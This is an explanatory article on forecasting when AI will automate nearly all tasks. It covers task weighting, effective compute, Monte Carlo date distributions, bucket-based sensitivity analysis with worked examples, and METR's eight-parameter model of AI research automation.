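# Forecasting when AI will automate nearly all tasks, and which inputs drive the date

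## Full automation as a forecasting target, and how a distribution of dates is computed

Forecasts of full automation estimate when AI could do all, or nearly all, of the tasks that people now do in some field of work. The field may be as narrow as AI research or as wide as the whole economy. The date depends on several uncertain quantities, including the growth of computing power and the difficulty of the last tasks, so it can't be predicted from a single trend. Forecasters therefore give a distribution, which spreads probability over many years, and usually quote its median, the date with half of the probability before it and half after.

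The evidence comes from three kinds of study. Simulation models calculate the date from assumptions about what determines it. Some cover only AI research, while others cover the whole economy. Measurements of existing AI systems supply numbers for some of those assumptions, such as how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Surveys collect experts' estimates of the date without using such a model.

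### Tasks and their weights

Jobs are too coarse a unit for this purpose, because an AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. This example comes from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at three AI conferences about "human tasks", defined as everything that people are currently paid to do. The definition doesn't specify how much each task should count.

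Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines the tasks to be automated. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, covers cognitive tasks, which are the parts of work that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber does many of them, such as looking at the leak and choosing a plan. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* divides work into its smallest subtasks, because an AI may manage some steps of writing a program and fail at others. An AI either can or cannot do each of these subtasks, so the percentage of tasks it can do has a clear meaning.

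Each task gets a weight according to what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = (pay that all workers earned while doing it) ÷ (pay that all workers earned in total)

The automation fraction is the share of a defined set of tasks that AI can do in place of people. In an economy of two people, suppose a lawyer on $100 an hour spends 10 hours a week drafting and 30 advising clients, while a clerk on $25 an hour spends 20 hours drafting and 20 filing. Together they earn $5,000 a week, of which $1,500 is for drafting, $3,000 for advising and $500 for filing. If the modeller weights tasks by pay, the weights are 30%, 60% and 10%, so an AI that can draft and file but not advise has an automation fraction of 0.4. If the modeller weights tasks by hours instead, the same AI has an automation fraction of 0.625.

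The list of tasks is fixed, which is a weakness because, as Davidson concedes, new tasks keep entering the economy and AI will add to them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI, arranges all labour tasks on a scale from 0 (simple) to 1 (complex), and it also adds no new ones. In both models, 100% automation therefore covers only the original tasks and doesn't settle whether people would have found other paid work by then.

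### Three choices that change the date

Automating AI research is a much narrower target than automating the economy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) centres on milestones inside a single AI company. An Automated Coder could replace the company's whole coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would make its human researchers obsolete as well. The model also gives a date for an AI that could take over 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but AI Futures Project calls the translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Davidson reports both kinds of date, and assumes that the cognitive tasks of software and hardware research will be somewhat easier for AI than those of the general economy. The two dates are therefore different, though in most of these models automating AI research helps bring the wider automation of work closer.

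What AI could do also differs from what employers use it for. Davidson counts a task as one that AI can "readily" perform if adapting the workflow would be profitable and organisations could finish adapting it within a year by making it a priority. To automate the task, AI also needs enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost nothing if the world's chips could run only one copy. Neither standard requires employers to have adopted AI for the task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, gave its respondents the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption."

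Dates for capability will normally be earlier than dates for deployment, because regulation, caution and inertia slow adoption. The Full Takeoff Model includes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson expects real adoption to be slower than the capabilities he simulates. But he thinks AI well beyond human ability might remove these obstacles itself, in which case much of its impact would arrive suddenly.

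The threshold also affects the date, by more than the difference between 90% and 99% suggests. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median respondent in 2018 gave AI systems an even chance of being able to do 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Those forecast years are out of date, but the 25-year gap between them is a reason not to compare a forecast for "most tasks" with one for "all tasks".

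### Effective compute, and the loop that the models share

"Compute" is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, so a raw count understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its chips while its researchers halve the number of operations needed for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold. *GATE* draws on studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months.

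Davidson splits the physical part in two, which gives a product of three terms:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates add, and a modeller can forecast each separately.

Reducing all of AI progress to one number is convenient but somewhat crude. *GATE* does not separately model the supply or quality of data, and it acknowledges that an algorithmic improvement may help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson's version makes the stronger assumption that some amount of computation, however enormous, would have been enough to train a fully capable AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce the amount needed. The simulated runs therefore exclude the possibility that full automation depends on a discovery nobody has made yet.

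A model uses a curve to convert effective compute into the fraction of tasks automated. In *GATE*, this fraction stays constant until compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Past the threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until all are automated. If AI starts at 20% and full automation requires four tenfold increases, each one adds 20 percentage points.

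*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written by Thomas Kwa for METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, uses an S-shaped logistic curve instead. The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the model gives no date for 100% and Kwa reports one for 99%. Measured in the logarithm of effective compute, 99% is about twice as far from the halfway point as 90% is, and 99.9% is about three times as far.

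The curve also creates a feedback loop, because automating AI research tasks speeds up further AI progress. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks instantly. Human researchers can then put all their hours into the remaining 1 − f, which raises the labour on each remaining task by a factor of 1/(1 − f). That factor is 2 when AI does half of the tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Research output rises by less, since experiments need chips as well as people, and further improvements in the algorithms may be harder to find.

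At each time step, the program multiplies its inputs to get the current effective compute, reads the automation fraction off the curve, calculates how much automation speeds up research, and raises software efficiency for the next step. METR's model takes the growth of chips and research staff as given, so its only feedback loop is through software. Models of the whole economy add a second loop, in which automation makes the economy larger and a larger economy can pay for more chips and research. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the output of each time step determines the capital, compute and automation available in the next, and only labour and general productivity follow a path set in advance.

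### From one run to a distribution

With every input parameter fixed, a model of this kind produces one trajectory and one date. An input parameter is an uncertain number that the modeller feeds in, such as the yearly growth of compute, and fixing it at a single value hides the uncertainty. Monte Carlo simulation puts the uncertainty back by running the model many times:

1. The modeller gives each input parameter a prior range, meaning the span of values it may take and how likely each part of the span is.
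2. The program draws one value for every input parameter at random from these ranges.
3. It runs the model forward and records the first date at which the automation fraction crosses the chosen threshold.
4. It repeats the draw and the run, thousands of times, and sorts the recorded dates.

Percentiles are then calculated by counting how many runs have crossed the threshold by each date. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the code the institute wrote for Davidson, summarises 10,000 runs. The 10th percentile is therefore the date by which 1,000 runs have crossed the threshold, and the median is the date by which 5,000 have. Each run's inputs are also recorded, so an analyst can later sort the runs into buckets and see which inputs move the median.

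Drawing the inputs involves judgement. Davidson chose a cautious value, a best guess and an aggressive value for each input parameter. Half of his draws fall between the cautious value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. He also linked the draws, so that when spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research tends to as well. These links push the earliest and latest dates further apart, because fast inputs tend to occur together instead of being offset by slow ones. Davidson suspects that he made the links too strong. METR draws its basic inputs independently.

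The median result of a Monte Carlo simulation can differ from the result of a single run with every input at its best guess. Davidson's best guesses give about five years between 20% and 100% automation, but his Monte Carlo median for the same interval is about three, partly because he discards draws that imply AI could already have automated more of the economy than it had.

The spread of dates measures the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, given one set of equations. An error in an equation affects all 10,000 runs, so adding more runs will not widen the distribution to account for it. Some forecasters therefore publish an all-things-considered forecast alongside the model's output, using their own judgment to adjust for what the model omits.

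### Runs that never arrive

Each simulation ends in a set year, and some runs get there without crossing the threshold for full automation. In the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the Full Takeoff Model's website, 89% of runs reach full automation before 2100. The other 11%, called non-arriving runs, reach it in 2100 or later, if at all. The median is preferable to the mean because these runs have no known date to average.

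In an example with ten runs, eight cross the threshold, in 2029, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2038, 2042, 2048 and 2058, and two never do. An average requires a date for every run, so the analyst must either invent dates for those two or drop them.

| Treatment of the two non-arriving runs | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as 2100 | 2040 | 2051 |
| Count them as 2200 | 2040 | 2071 |
| Leave them out | 2036 | 2039 |

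The mean moves by twenty years when the analyst extends the calendar by a century, although nothing about the simulated world has changed. The median of all ten runs does not move, because the exact dates of the two runs don't affect it as long as both fall after the middle of the ordered dates.

The Full Takeoff Model's output shows the same effect, with a median of 2043 for full automation and a mean of 2051.5. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of 2052 or 2053 if runs that don't reach full automation before the simulation ends are counted as arriving in 2100, and 2046 or 2047 if they are excluded. The published mean therefore very probably counts those runs as arriving in 2100.

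Leaving out the runs that don't reach the milestone before the simulation ends, as in the table's last row, gives a conditional median, which is the median date among the runs that do. It is never later than the median of all runs. If 80% of runs arrive, half of the arriving runs are 40% of all runs, so the conditional median is the date by which 40% of all runs have arrived, the 40th percentile. In the example, that is 2036 instead of 2040. The conditional median is the 30th percentile when 60% of runs arrive and the 20th when 40% arrive. In the 40% case, the median of all runs falls after the end of the simulation.

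Conditioning is sometimes unavoidable. A run that never reaches 100% automation has no interval between 20% and 100%, so Davidson reports that interval only for runs that reach 100% by 2100. The same problem arises in surveys when a respondent answers "never". Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any forecast of more than 5,000 years as "never". For the 99% threshold, 15 of their 164 complete responses contained such an answer, and they appear to have excluded those answers from the numerical analysis. If so, their median of 50 years covers only respondents who thought the 99% threshold would ever be reached.

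## Finding which inputs move the median by sorting runs into buckets

The forecast uses only the date from each simulated run, while sensitivity analysis also uses the recorded inputs to work out how much of the spread in dates comes from each input. Two forecasters can share a median and disagree about almost every assumption behind it, so it helps to know which disagreements would change the date.

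### The procedure

1. Sort all the runs by the value of one input, from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into buckets that hold equal numbers of runs. With 10,000 runs and 20 buckets, the first bucket holds the 500 runs with the lowest values.
3. Find the median date in each bucket.
4. Plot the medians in order and join them with a line.
5. Sort the same runs by the next input, and repeat until every input has a line.

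Inside a bucket, the chosen input hardly varies, while the others vary about as much as they do across all runs, provided the program drew them independently. Differences between the bucket medians therefore come from the chosen input, apart from some sampling noise. They show the input's main effect, which is how far the typical result moves when that input changes and all the others keep varying. The steeper the line through the bucket medians, the more the typical date depends on the input, and a flat line means it doesn't depend on it at all. METR plots the same relationship for each input of its model of AI research automation.

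Sorting runs into buckets uses the existing sample, so it needs no new runs. Statisticians call this the one-sample or given-data approach, and *Bayesian estimation of probabilistic sensitivity measures* (2019) points out that the number of runs it requires is the size of that sample, however many inputs there are. The alternative is to fix one input at a value, rerun the model many times with fresh draws of the others, and repeat this for every value of every input, which takes a very large number of runs when there are many inputs.

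Sorting runs into buckets can require far fewer runs than the nested method. In *Global sensitivity measures from given data*, Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) analysed a model with 872 uncertain inputs that NASA and the Idaho National Laboratory use to assess the risks of lunar missions. They estimated that the nested method would take about 230 million runs, and a more efficient design about 57 million. Sorting into buckets took only the 65,536 runs they already had, plus ten minutes on a personal computer. They also found that using more than 50 equal-sized buckets barely changes the accuracy of the estimates.

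### Nine runs worked by hand

A model with two inputs is small enough to check with a pencil. Let D be the distance to full automation in orders of magnitude of effective compute, so that D = 3 means effective compute must grow a thousandfold. Let g be the speed, in orders of magnitude a year. The number of years to full automation is then

T = D / g

Suppose D may be 3, 6 or 9 and g may be 0.8, 1 or 1.25, with every value equally likely. Nine runs cover all the combinations:

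| Years to full automation | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.25 | Median of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| D = 6 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| D = 9 | 11.25 | 9 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Median of the column | 7.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 6 (all nine runs) |

Sorting by D makes each row a bucket, with medians of 3, 6 and 9 years. Sorting by g makes each column a bucket, with medians of 7.5, 6 and 4.8 years. The swing, which is the gap between the highest and lowest bucket medians, is 6 years for D and 2.7 years for g, so D affects the median more.

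When comparing inputs, the analyst should plot the medians with every input's range stretched to the same width, for example by using percentiles on the horizontal axis. The input with the larger swing then has the steeper line. Plotting against raw values can make the wrong input look like the driver, because the slopes then show the change in the median per unit of each input. The line for g falls by 6 years per unit and the line for D rises by only 1 year per unit, but g never moves by a whole unit because its range is only 0.45 wide.

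### The ranking depends on the prior ranges

Suppose better evidence narrows D to 5, 6 or 7, while g keeps its old range. The overall median is still 6 years. Sorting by D now gives medians of 5, 6 and 7, a swing of 2 years. Sorting by g still gives 7.5, 6 and 4.8, a swing of 2.7 years. The speed g is now the bigger driver, although the equation is the same and one order of magnitude of distance still adds as many years as before.

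A bucket plot therefore reflects both how strongly the model responds to an input and how unsure the modeller is about that input, so a claim like "compute growth matters most" depends on both. Forecasters who rank the inputs differently may agree about how AI progress works and differ only in how wide they made the ranges. An overconfident modeller can also make an important input look unimportant by giving it a narrow range, because its line will then be nearly flat.

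In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) repeat an earlier warning that modellers may deliberately "massage" their input ranges when an honest analysis would give an inconveniently wide result. They also say that in disputes over regulation, companies tend to inflate the uncertainty and regulators tend to deflate it. They ask modellers to be frank about where their ranges came from. According to the 2017 preprint of their review, the shape of a range matters as well as its width, because an input that usually falls near the middle of its range moves the output less than one that is equally likely to fall anywhere in it.

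### Putting a number on each input's share

The swing uses only the highest and lowest buckets. Statisticians usually prefer the first-order Sobol index, which uses all of them:

first-order index of X = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

E[T | X] is the average of T among runs that share a value of X, which in practice means the average within a bucket. The top of the fraction measures how much those averages vary between buckets, and the bottom measures how much T varies over all runs. An index of 1 means that X alone determines the date. If the inputs are independent, the index is also the share of the variance in T that learning the true value of X would remove, on average. The index is named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who published it in the 1990s, though Karl Pearson had proposed the same ratio in 1905.

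In the nine-run example with the wide range for D, the average of all runs is 6.1 years and the variance is 7.625. The averages of the three D buckets are 3.05, 6.1 and 9.15, and their variance is 6.20. The averages of the three g buckets are 7.5, 6 and 4.8, and their variance is 1.22. Dividing each of these variances by the total variance of 7.625 gives an index of 0.81 for D and 0.16 for g. The remaining 0.03 comes from their interaction, since the effect of each input depends on the value of the other.

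| | D = 3, 6 or 9 | D = 5, 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Swing from D | 6 years | 2 years |
| Swing from g | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| First-order index of D | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| First-order index of g | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Interaction | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The distance D and g interact because T = D / g. Raising g from 0.8 to 1.25 shortens T by 1.35 years when D is 3 and by 4.05 years when D is 9. The bucket medians for g show a reduction of 2.7 years, which is correct only for the middle distance.

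An input's total-effect index is the share of the variance it causes on its own plus the share from every interaction it takes part in. To calculate it for D, the analyst holds g fixed, finds the variance that D still causes, averages that variance over the values of g, and divides by the variance of all runs. When D has the wide range, the index is 0.84 for D and 0.19 for g. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

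Learning the true value of an input with a high first-order index would narrow the forecast by a lot. *What about totals?* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2013) explains that a total effect of zero means the output doesn't depend on the input at all, so the modeller can fix it at any value. A first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify this. Total effects are harder to estimate from existing runs. Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith called this an open problem in 2013, and the standard method needs a specially designed set of extra runs.

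Both indices also depend on the scale of the output. If the analyst uses the logarithm of T instead of T, the division becomes a subtraction, the interaction vanishes, and the shares become 0.86 for D and 0.14 for g. Bucket medians are less affected by the choice of scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change which run is in the middle of a bucket.

### Changing one input at a time

A quicker and very common method starts from a baseline run with every input at its best guess. The modeller sets one input to its low value and then its high value, records how the date changes, and resets that input before moving to the next. Statisticians call this one-at-a-time analysis. The results usually appear in a tornado chart, where each input has a horizontal bar running from the earliest date it produced to the latest. The longest bar goes on top, so the chart narrows towards the bottom like a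 tornado.

In the nine-run example, the baseline of D = 6 and g = 1 gives 6 years. Changing only D gives 3 and 9 years, and changing only g gives 7.5 and 4.8. These match the bucket medians, so the quick method ranks the two inputs correctly here. But it uses only five of the nine combinations, leaving out the four in which both inputs change. Its results range from 3 to 9 years, while the full set ranges from 2.4 to 11.25. Adding the separate delays, 3 years for the longer distance and 1.5 for the slower growth, predicts 10.5 years when both occur, which is 0.75 less than the 11.25 years in the full set.

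Moving one input at a time leaves more corners untested as inputs are added. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof of how inefficient the method is. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at its centre. Moving each input alone as far as it will go reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills about half of the cube. The equivalent share is about 1.6% with eight inputs, the number in METR's model, and 0.25% with ten.

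Leaving this much of the space unexplored matters only if the model behaves differently there than it does near the baseline. If a model simply adds up its inputs, changing one at a time gives exact answers. But in forecasts of full automation, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, because the models divide distances by speeds, apply nonlinear curves to effective compute, and feed automation back into research.

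Saltelli and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2017 that combined sensitivity analysis, uncertainty and modelling, found about 6,000, and took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas. They reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 41% used global methods, which vary the inputs together, and 34% varied one input at a time. The other 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. At least 61% of the papers used nonlinear models, for which one-at-a-time analysis isn't valid.

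Their paper's abstract puts the share of inadequate work at 42%, while its conclusion gives a range of just over 20% to 65%. The low end generously assumes that every model of unclear form was linear. The counts by method are the most reliable figures because they don't depend on guesses about the models. The sample consists of highly cited papers, so the reviewers think ordinary practice is probably no better.

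Studies in medicine and economics often pair a full Monte Carlo simulation of the uncertainty with a ranking of the inputs made by changing one at a time. Davidson's report on the Full Takeoff Model does the same, and Epoch AI describes the ranking on the model's website as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Doing both is wasteful, because the Monte Carlo runs already contain the data needed for a better ranking. Modellers understandably still like the quick one-at-a-time method, because the cause of any change is clear when only one input has moved, and a model is less likely to crash close to its baseline.

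Readers of a tornado chart should check how the analyst chose the ends of the bars. Some analysts move each input to the ends of its prior range. Others move every input by the same percentage, which ignores the modeller's uncertainty. In the nine-run example, moving either D or g by 10% each way shifts the date by 1.2 years in total, so their bars are equally long, although D accounts for five times as much of the variance as g does. An analyst can also draw each bar from the input's lowest bucket median to its highest. The chart looks the same, but the other inputs vary while each bar is measured.

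### What the buckets miss

An input whose line is flat can still strongly affect the date by interacting with another input. For example, AI developers might adopt one of two training methods and one of two chip designs, with automation taking 5 years if the method suits the chips and 15 if it doesn't. Sorting by method puts equal numbers of 5s and 15s into each bucket, and so does sorting by chip design. Both lines are therefore flat at 10 years and both first-order indices are zero, even though the two inputs together completely determine the date and each has a total effect of 1.

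Interactions that pure are rare, but weaker ones can add up. In the NASA model, the 872 first-order indices sum to about 0.42, so the inputs acting separately explain less than half of the variance. One input ranked third by its first-order index but first on a broader measure that includes interactions. Summing the indices is an easy way to check for interactions. If the total is far below 1 and the inputs are independent, the separate lines miss much of the inputs' combined effect. The analyst can then sort by two inputs at once and colour a grid by the median in each cell, though with ten levels of each input, 10,000 runs leave only 100 per cell.

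Correlated inputs cause the opposite problem, in which one input's line is steep because of another input's effect. Suppose companies spend more when the goal looks further away, so that a distance of 3 always comes with a speed of 0.8, a distance of 6 with a speed of 1, and a distance of 9 with a speed of 1.25. The three possible runs take 3.75, 6 and 7.2 years. Sorting by speed gives medians that rise from 3.75 to 7.2 years, as though faster growth delayed automation, but the delay comes from the longer distances in the faster runs. Correlations in actual models are weaker, but they distort the lines in the same way. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson linked the growth of software and hardware spending, so a bucket of runs with fast-growing software spending also tends to have fast-growing hardware spending. METR draws its basic inputs independently, but it calculates two of the exponents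 in its equations from the same pair of draws, so those exponents are correlated.

The line correctly describes what a forecaster should expect after learning the speed, since the speed is also a clue to the distance. It doesn't describe what would happen if someone changed the speed and left the distance alone, which is usually what readers want to know when they ask what drives the date. Analysts can avoid confusing the two by grouping linked inputs and reporting one effect for each group.

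Medians also reveal little about the tails. An input might leave every bucket's median unchanged and still make very late dates much more likely. The Ishigami function, a standard test case in this literature, has an input that works similarly. The input's fourth power multiplies a term that averages zero, so results spread more widely as the input moves away from zero in either direction, but their average stays the same. The input's first-order index is therefore exactly zero. To detect such inputs, Plischke and colleagues also compare the whole distribution in each bucket with the distribution of all runs. Forecasters can get much of the benefit by also plotting each bucket's 10th and 90th percentiles.

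Small buckets give noisy medians. If the dates in a bucket follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, the median of 500 runs will typically be off by about half a year, and the median of 20 runs by nearly three years. The swing magnifies this noise because it is the gap between the highest and lowest medians. With 50 buckets of 20 runs each, an input with no effect would show a swing of about 12 years.

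Plischke and colleagues guard against noise by adding a dummy input that the model doesn't use. In their test on the Ishigami function with 8,192 runs, the dummy scored 0.06 on their distribution measure, though its true value is zero, while the real inputs scored between 0.16 and 0.39. An input that scores close to the dummy may have no real effect. They also use the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how much the result varies. In the NASA model, 1,024 runs were enough to separate the three leading inputs from three minor ones. A harder test with 21 inputs needed 16,384 runs to clearly separate the groups of high, medium and low importance.

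Sorting runs can't expose a mistake in the equations, because every run shares it. Saltelli and colleagues quote the geologist Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, who wrote that such an analysis finds the sensitivity of the parameter in the equation, "not the sensitivity of the parameter in nature". When METR's model appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, one commenter found it "implausibly confident in 99% automation before 2040". Sorting the model's runs can't settle that complaint, because it is about possibilities that few or none of the runs contain.

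Modellers can include some of their uncertainty about the model's structure in the simulation. If they are unsure whether automation follows a straight line or an S-shaped curve, they can have the program pick one at random in each run, then sort the runs by curve. The gap between the two groups' median dates shows how much the choice of curve matters. This only works for alternatives that somebody has thought of and written down.

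### Buckets with runs that never arrive

The analyst includes non-arriving runs in each bucket's median, as in the overall median, and ranks them after all the runs that arrive. A percentile that falls among the non-arriving runs has no exact date, so the *Monte Carlo analysis* on the Full Takeoff Model's website gives the 90th percentile for full automation as "≥ 2100".

When an input matters, the runs that don't reach near-full automation before 2100 tend to fall in the buckets where that input slows progress. Suppose 1,100 of 10,000 runs (11%) don't reach it before 2100, and each of ten buckets holds 1,000 runs. If more than 500 of those 1,100 runs fall in one bucket, that bucket's median is "2100 or later". This median is best drawn as an arrow at the top of the chart, and the swing between bucket medians is then a minimum.

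Dropping the runs in which automation never arrives makes an important input look weaker. Suppose automation arrives in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2038 and 2044 in the fast bucket's five runs. In the slow bucket, it arrives in 2040, 2055 and 2080, and never arrives in the other two runs. The medians are 2035 and 2080, a swing of 45 years. Without the two non-arriving runs, the slow bucket's median falls to 2055 and the swing to 20 years. A second chart with the share of runs in each bucket that reach automation would show how many were dropped.

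Sobol indices have no comparable remedy because they are based on variance, which, like a mean, changes with whatever dates the analyst invents for the runs that lack one. One solution is to replace the date with an output that every run has, such as 1 if the run reached full automation by 2040 and 0 if it didn't.

### Which input is worth measuring

If the only aim is to narrow the forecast, the first-order index ranks which inputs are most worth learning about, because it gives the share of variance that learning each input would remove on average. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists this kind of "data worth assessment" among the main uses of sensitivity analysis. Someone making a decision needs a slightly different calculation, because information helps them only if it could change the decision.

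The expected value of perfect information about an input is the average gain from learning its true value before making a decision. Strong and Oakley (2013), in *An Efficient Method for Computing Single-Parameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information*, calculate it with the same buckets. They sort the runs by one input, cut them into equal groups, and find the best decision in each group. They then average the payoffs of those decisions and subtract the average payoff of the single decision that is best over all runs.

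In the nine-run example with the wide range for D, suppose a funder must choose between a short research programme and a long one. The short programme yields 6 units regardless of when full automation arrives. The long one yields 10 if full automation is more than five years away, and otherwise nothing. Full automation takes longer than five years in five of the nine runs, so the long programme yields 5.6 on average and the funder picks the short one.

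If the funder could learn D first, the short programme would be best at a distance of 3, with a payoff of 6. The long programme would be best at distances of 6 and 9, with average payoffs of 6.7 and 10. The average over the three buckets is 7.6, so learning D is worth about 1.6 units. The same calculation for g gives best payoffs of 6.7, 6.7 and 6, which average 6.4, so learning g is worth about 0.4 units.

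If the short programme yields only 2, the long one is better before the funder learns anything, and also in every bucket of g, where it yields 6.7, 6.7 and 3.3. Learning g is therefore worth nothing to this funder, although g still moves the median by 2.7 years. Learning D is worth about 0.7, because the funder would switch to the short programme at a distance of 3.

Strong and Oakley tried the method on a hypothetical choice between two medical treatments, with 19 uncertain inputs, some of them correlated. With a million runs in 1,000 buckets, they put the value of information for one input at £612.63, against £612.38 from a near-exact calculation. For 13 of the 19 inputs, the value was less than a penny each. Very small buckets inflate the value of information because chance makes one option look better than it is, and a single bucket holding all the runs gives a value of zero. Their estimate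 was stable for buckets of 100 to 100,000 runs.

These figures are upper bounds. A real study of how fast algorithms improve, for example, would narrow the range without reducing it to a point, and it would take money and time. The most valuable input may also be one that nobody knows how to measure. A single study often informs several inputs at once, and simple sorting works poorly in that case because each extra input divides the runs into smaller buckets. Strong, Oakley and Brennan (2014) replaced the buckets with a regression, which fits a smooth surface through the existing runs and estimates the value of learning several inputs together.

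## A small simulation: METR's eight-parameter model of AI research automation

Thomas Kwa's model for METR forecasts when AI will automate AI research and development. It has two equations and eight parameters, so a reader can follow one run with a calculator. Kwa started from the AI Futures Model, the 33-parameter simulation that *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents. He found it very complex and didn't accept how strongly its dates depend on one assumption about time horizons. He spent about 15 hours building and writing up his own version, and he warns that his opinions on its parameters could change.

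Kwa treats software engineering and research taste, the judgement used to choose experiments, as a single skill. The model therefore estimates when AI can replace coders or researchers. It isn't meant to forecast how quickly AI would improve after that.

### The two equations

The first equation gives the speed of software progress:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of the same chips. S′ is its rate of change.
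- L is the amount of human research labour.
- f is the automation fraction, here the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- C is physical compute.
- α and ζ (zeta) set how strongly research responds to more labour and more compute.
- β (beta) sets how much harder each further improvement in software becomes.

Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L / (1 − f) is the labour on each remaining task. The model multiplies powers of the labour and compute terms to get research production, R, a form economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. With α at 0.2, ten times as much labour per task multiplies R by only 1.6.

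The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by S:

S′ / S = R / S^β

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency. If β is 0, that rate depends only on research production, not on the current level of S. If β is 1, each unit of research adds the same absolute amount to S, so the percentage gain shrinks as S grows. Kwa scales the equation so that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026.

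The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the automation fraction:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_hac))

E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed at which further effective compute turns into further automation. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The same equation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share of tasks AI can do divided by the share it can't:

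f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E_hac)^v

When effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v), the odds grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. If the odds start even, the automation fraction rises from 50% to 73%. This is why 1/v measures automation slowness. At a slowness of 1.5, that increase requires 4.5 times as much effective compute, and at 4.2, 67 times as much.

### The ranges

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
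|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Automation fraction in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | grows 2.6x a year until 2029; the yearly factor then falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |

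Kwa describes these numbers as educated guesses based on other models and asking around. Another researcher, David Rein, would start the range for slowness at 2.1 instead of 1.5.

The program draws each uncertain input from a triangular distribution. The probability rises linearly from zero at one end of the range to a peak, then falls linearly to zero at the other end, so extreme values are rare. If the peak is in the middle, half of all draws fall in the central 29% of the range, which for slowness is about 2.5 to 3.2.

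The starting automation fraction determines E_hac, the effective compute at which AI reaches 50% automation. If the starting fraction is 37.5%, the middle of its range, and slowness is 2.85, E_hac is about 4.3 times the effective compute of January 2026. The model equates uplift with 1 / (1 − f), where f is the automation fraction, so the starting range of 25% to 50% corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

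That range may already be too low for at least one company. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated from code output that AI coding agents had multiplied Anthropic researchers' output by about 2.5. If that factor is read as 1 / (1 − f), the automation fraction was 60% by the second quarter of the year. The upper end of the February range, projected to the same months at middle slowness, gives about 59%. The comparison is inexact because Kwa estimated how much more each researcher produces, while the model's uplift counts how many extra researchers AI is worth.

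### Assumptions chosen to make the date later

Kwa's first version lists three deliberately conservative assumptions:

1. **No accelerating time horizon.** The AI Futures Model allows each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. Kwa leaves time horizons out and starts from software efficiency growing fivefold a year.
2. **No full automation.** The automation fraction approaches 100% but never gets there. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI can do all of it at some finite level of effective compute. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.
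3. **No substitution between tasks.** If AI can write code but can't choose experiments, extra code does nothing to make up for the shortage of well-chosen experiments. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that hasn't become faster limits the speed of the whole.

In a revision dated 11 February, METR (2026) keeps only the second and third. Slower-than-exponential growth, previously an assumption, now "happens to be" the result of the chosen parameters and of leaving out research taste.

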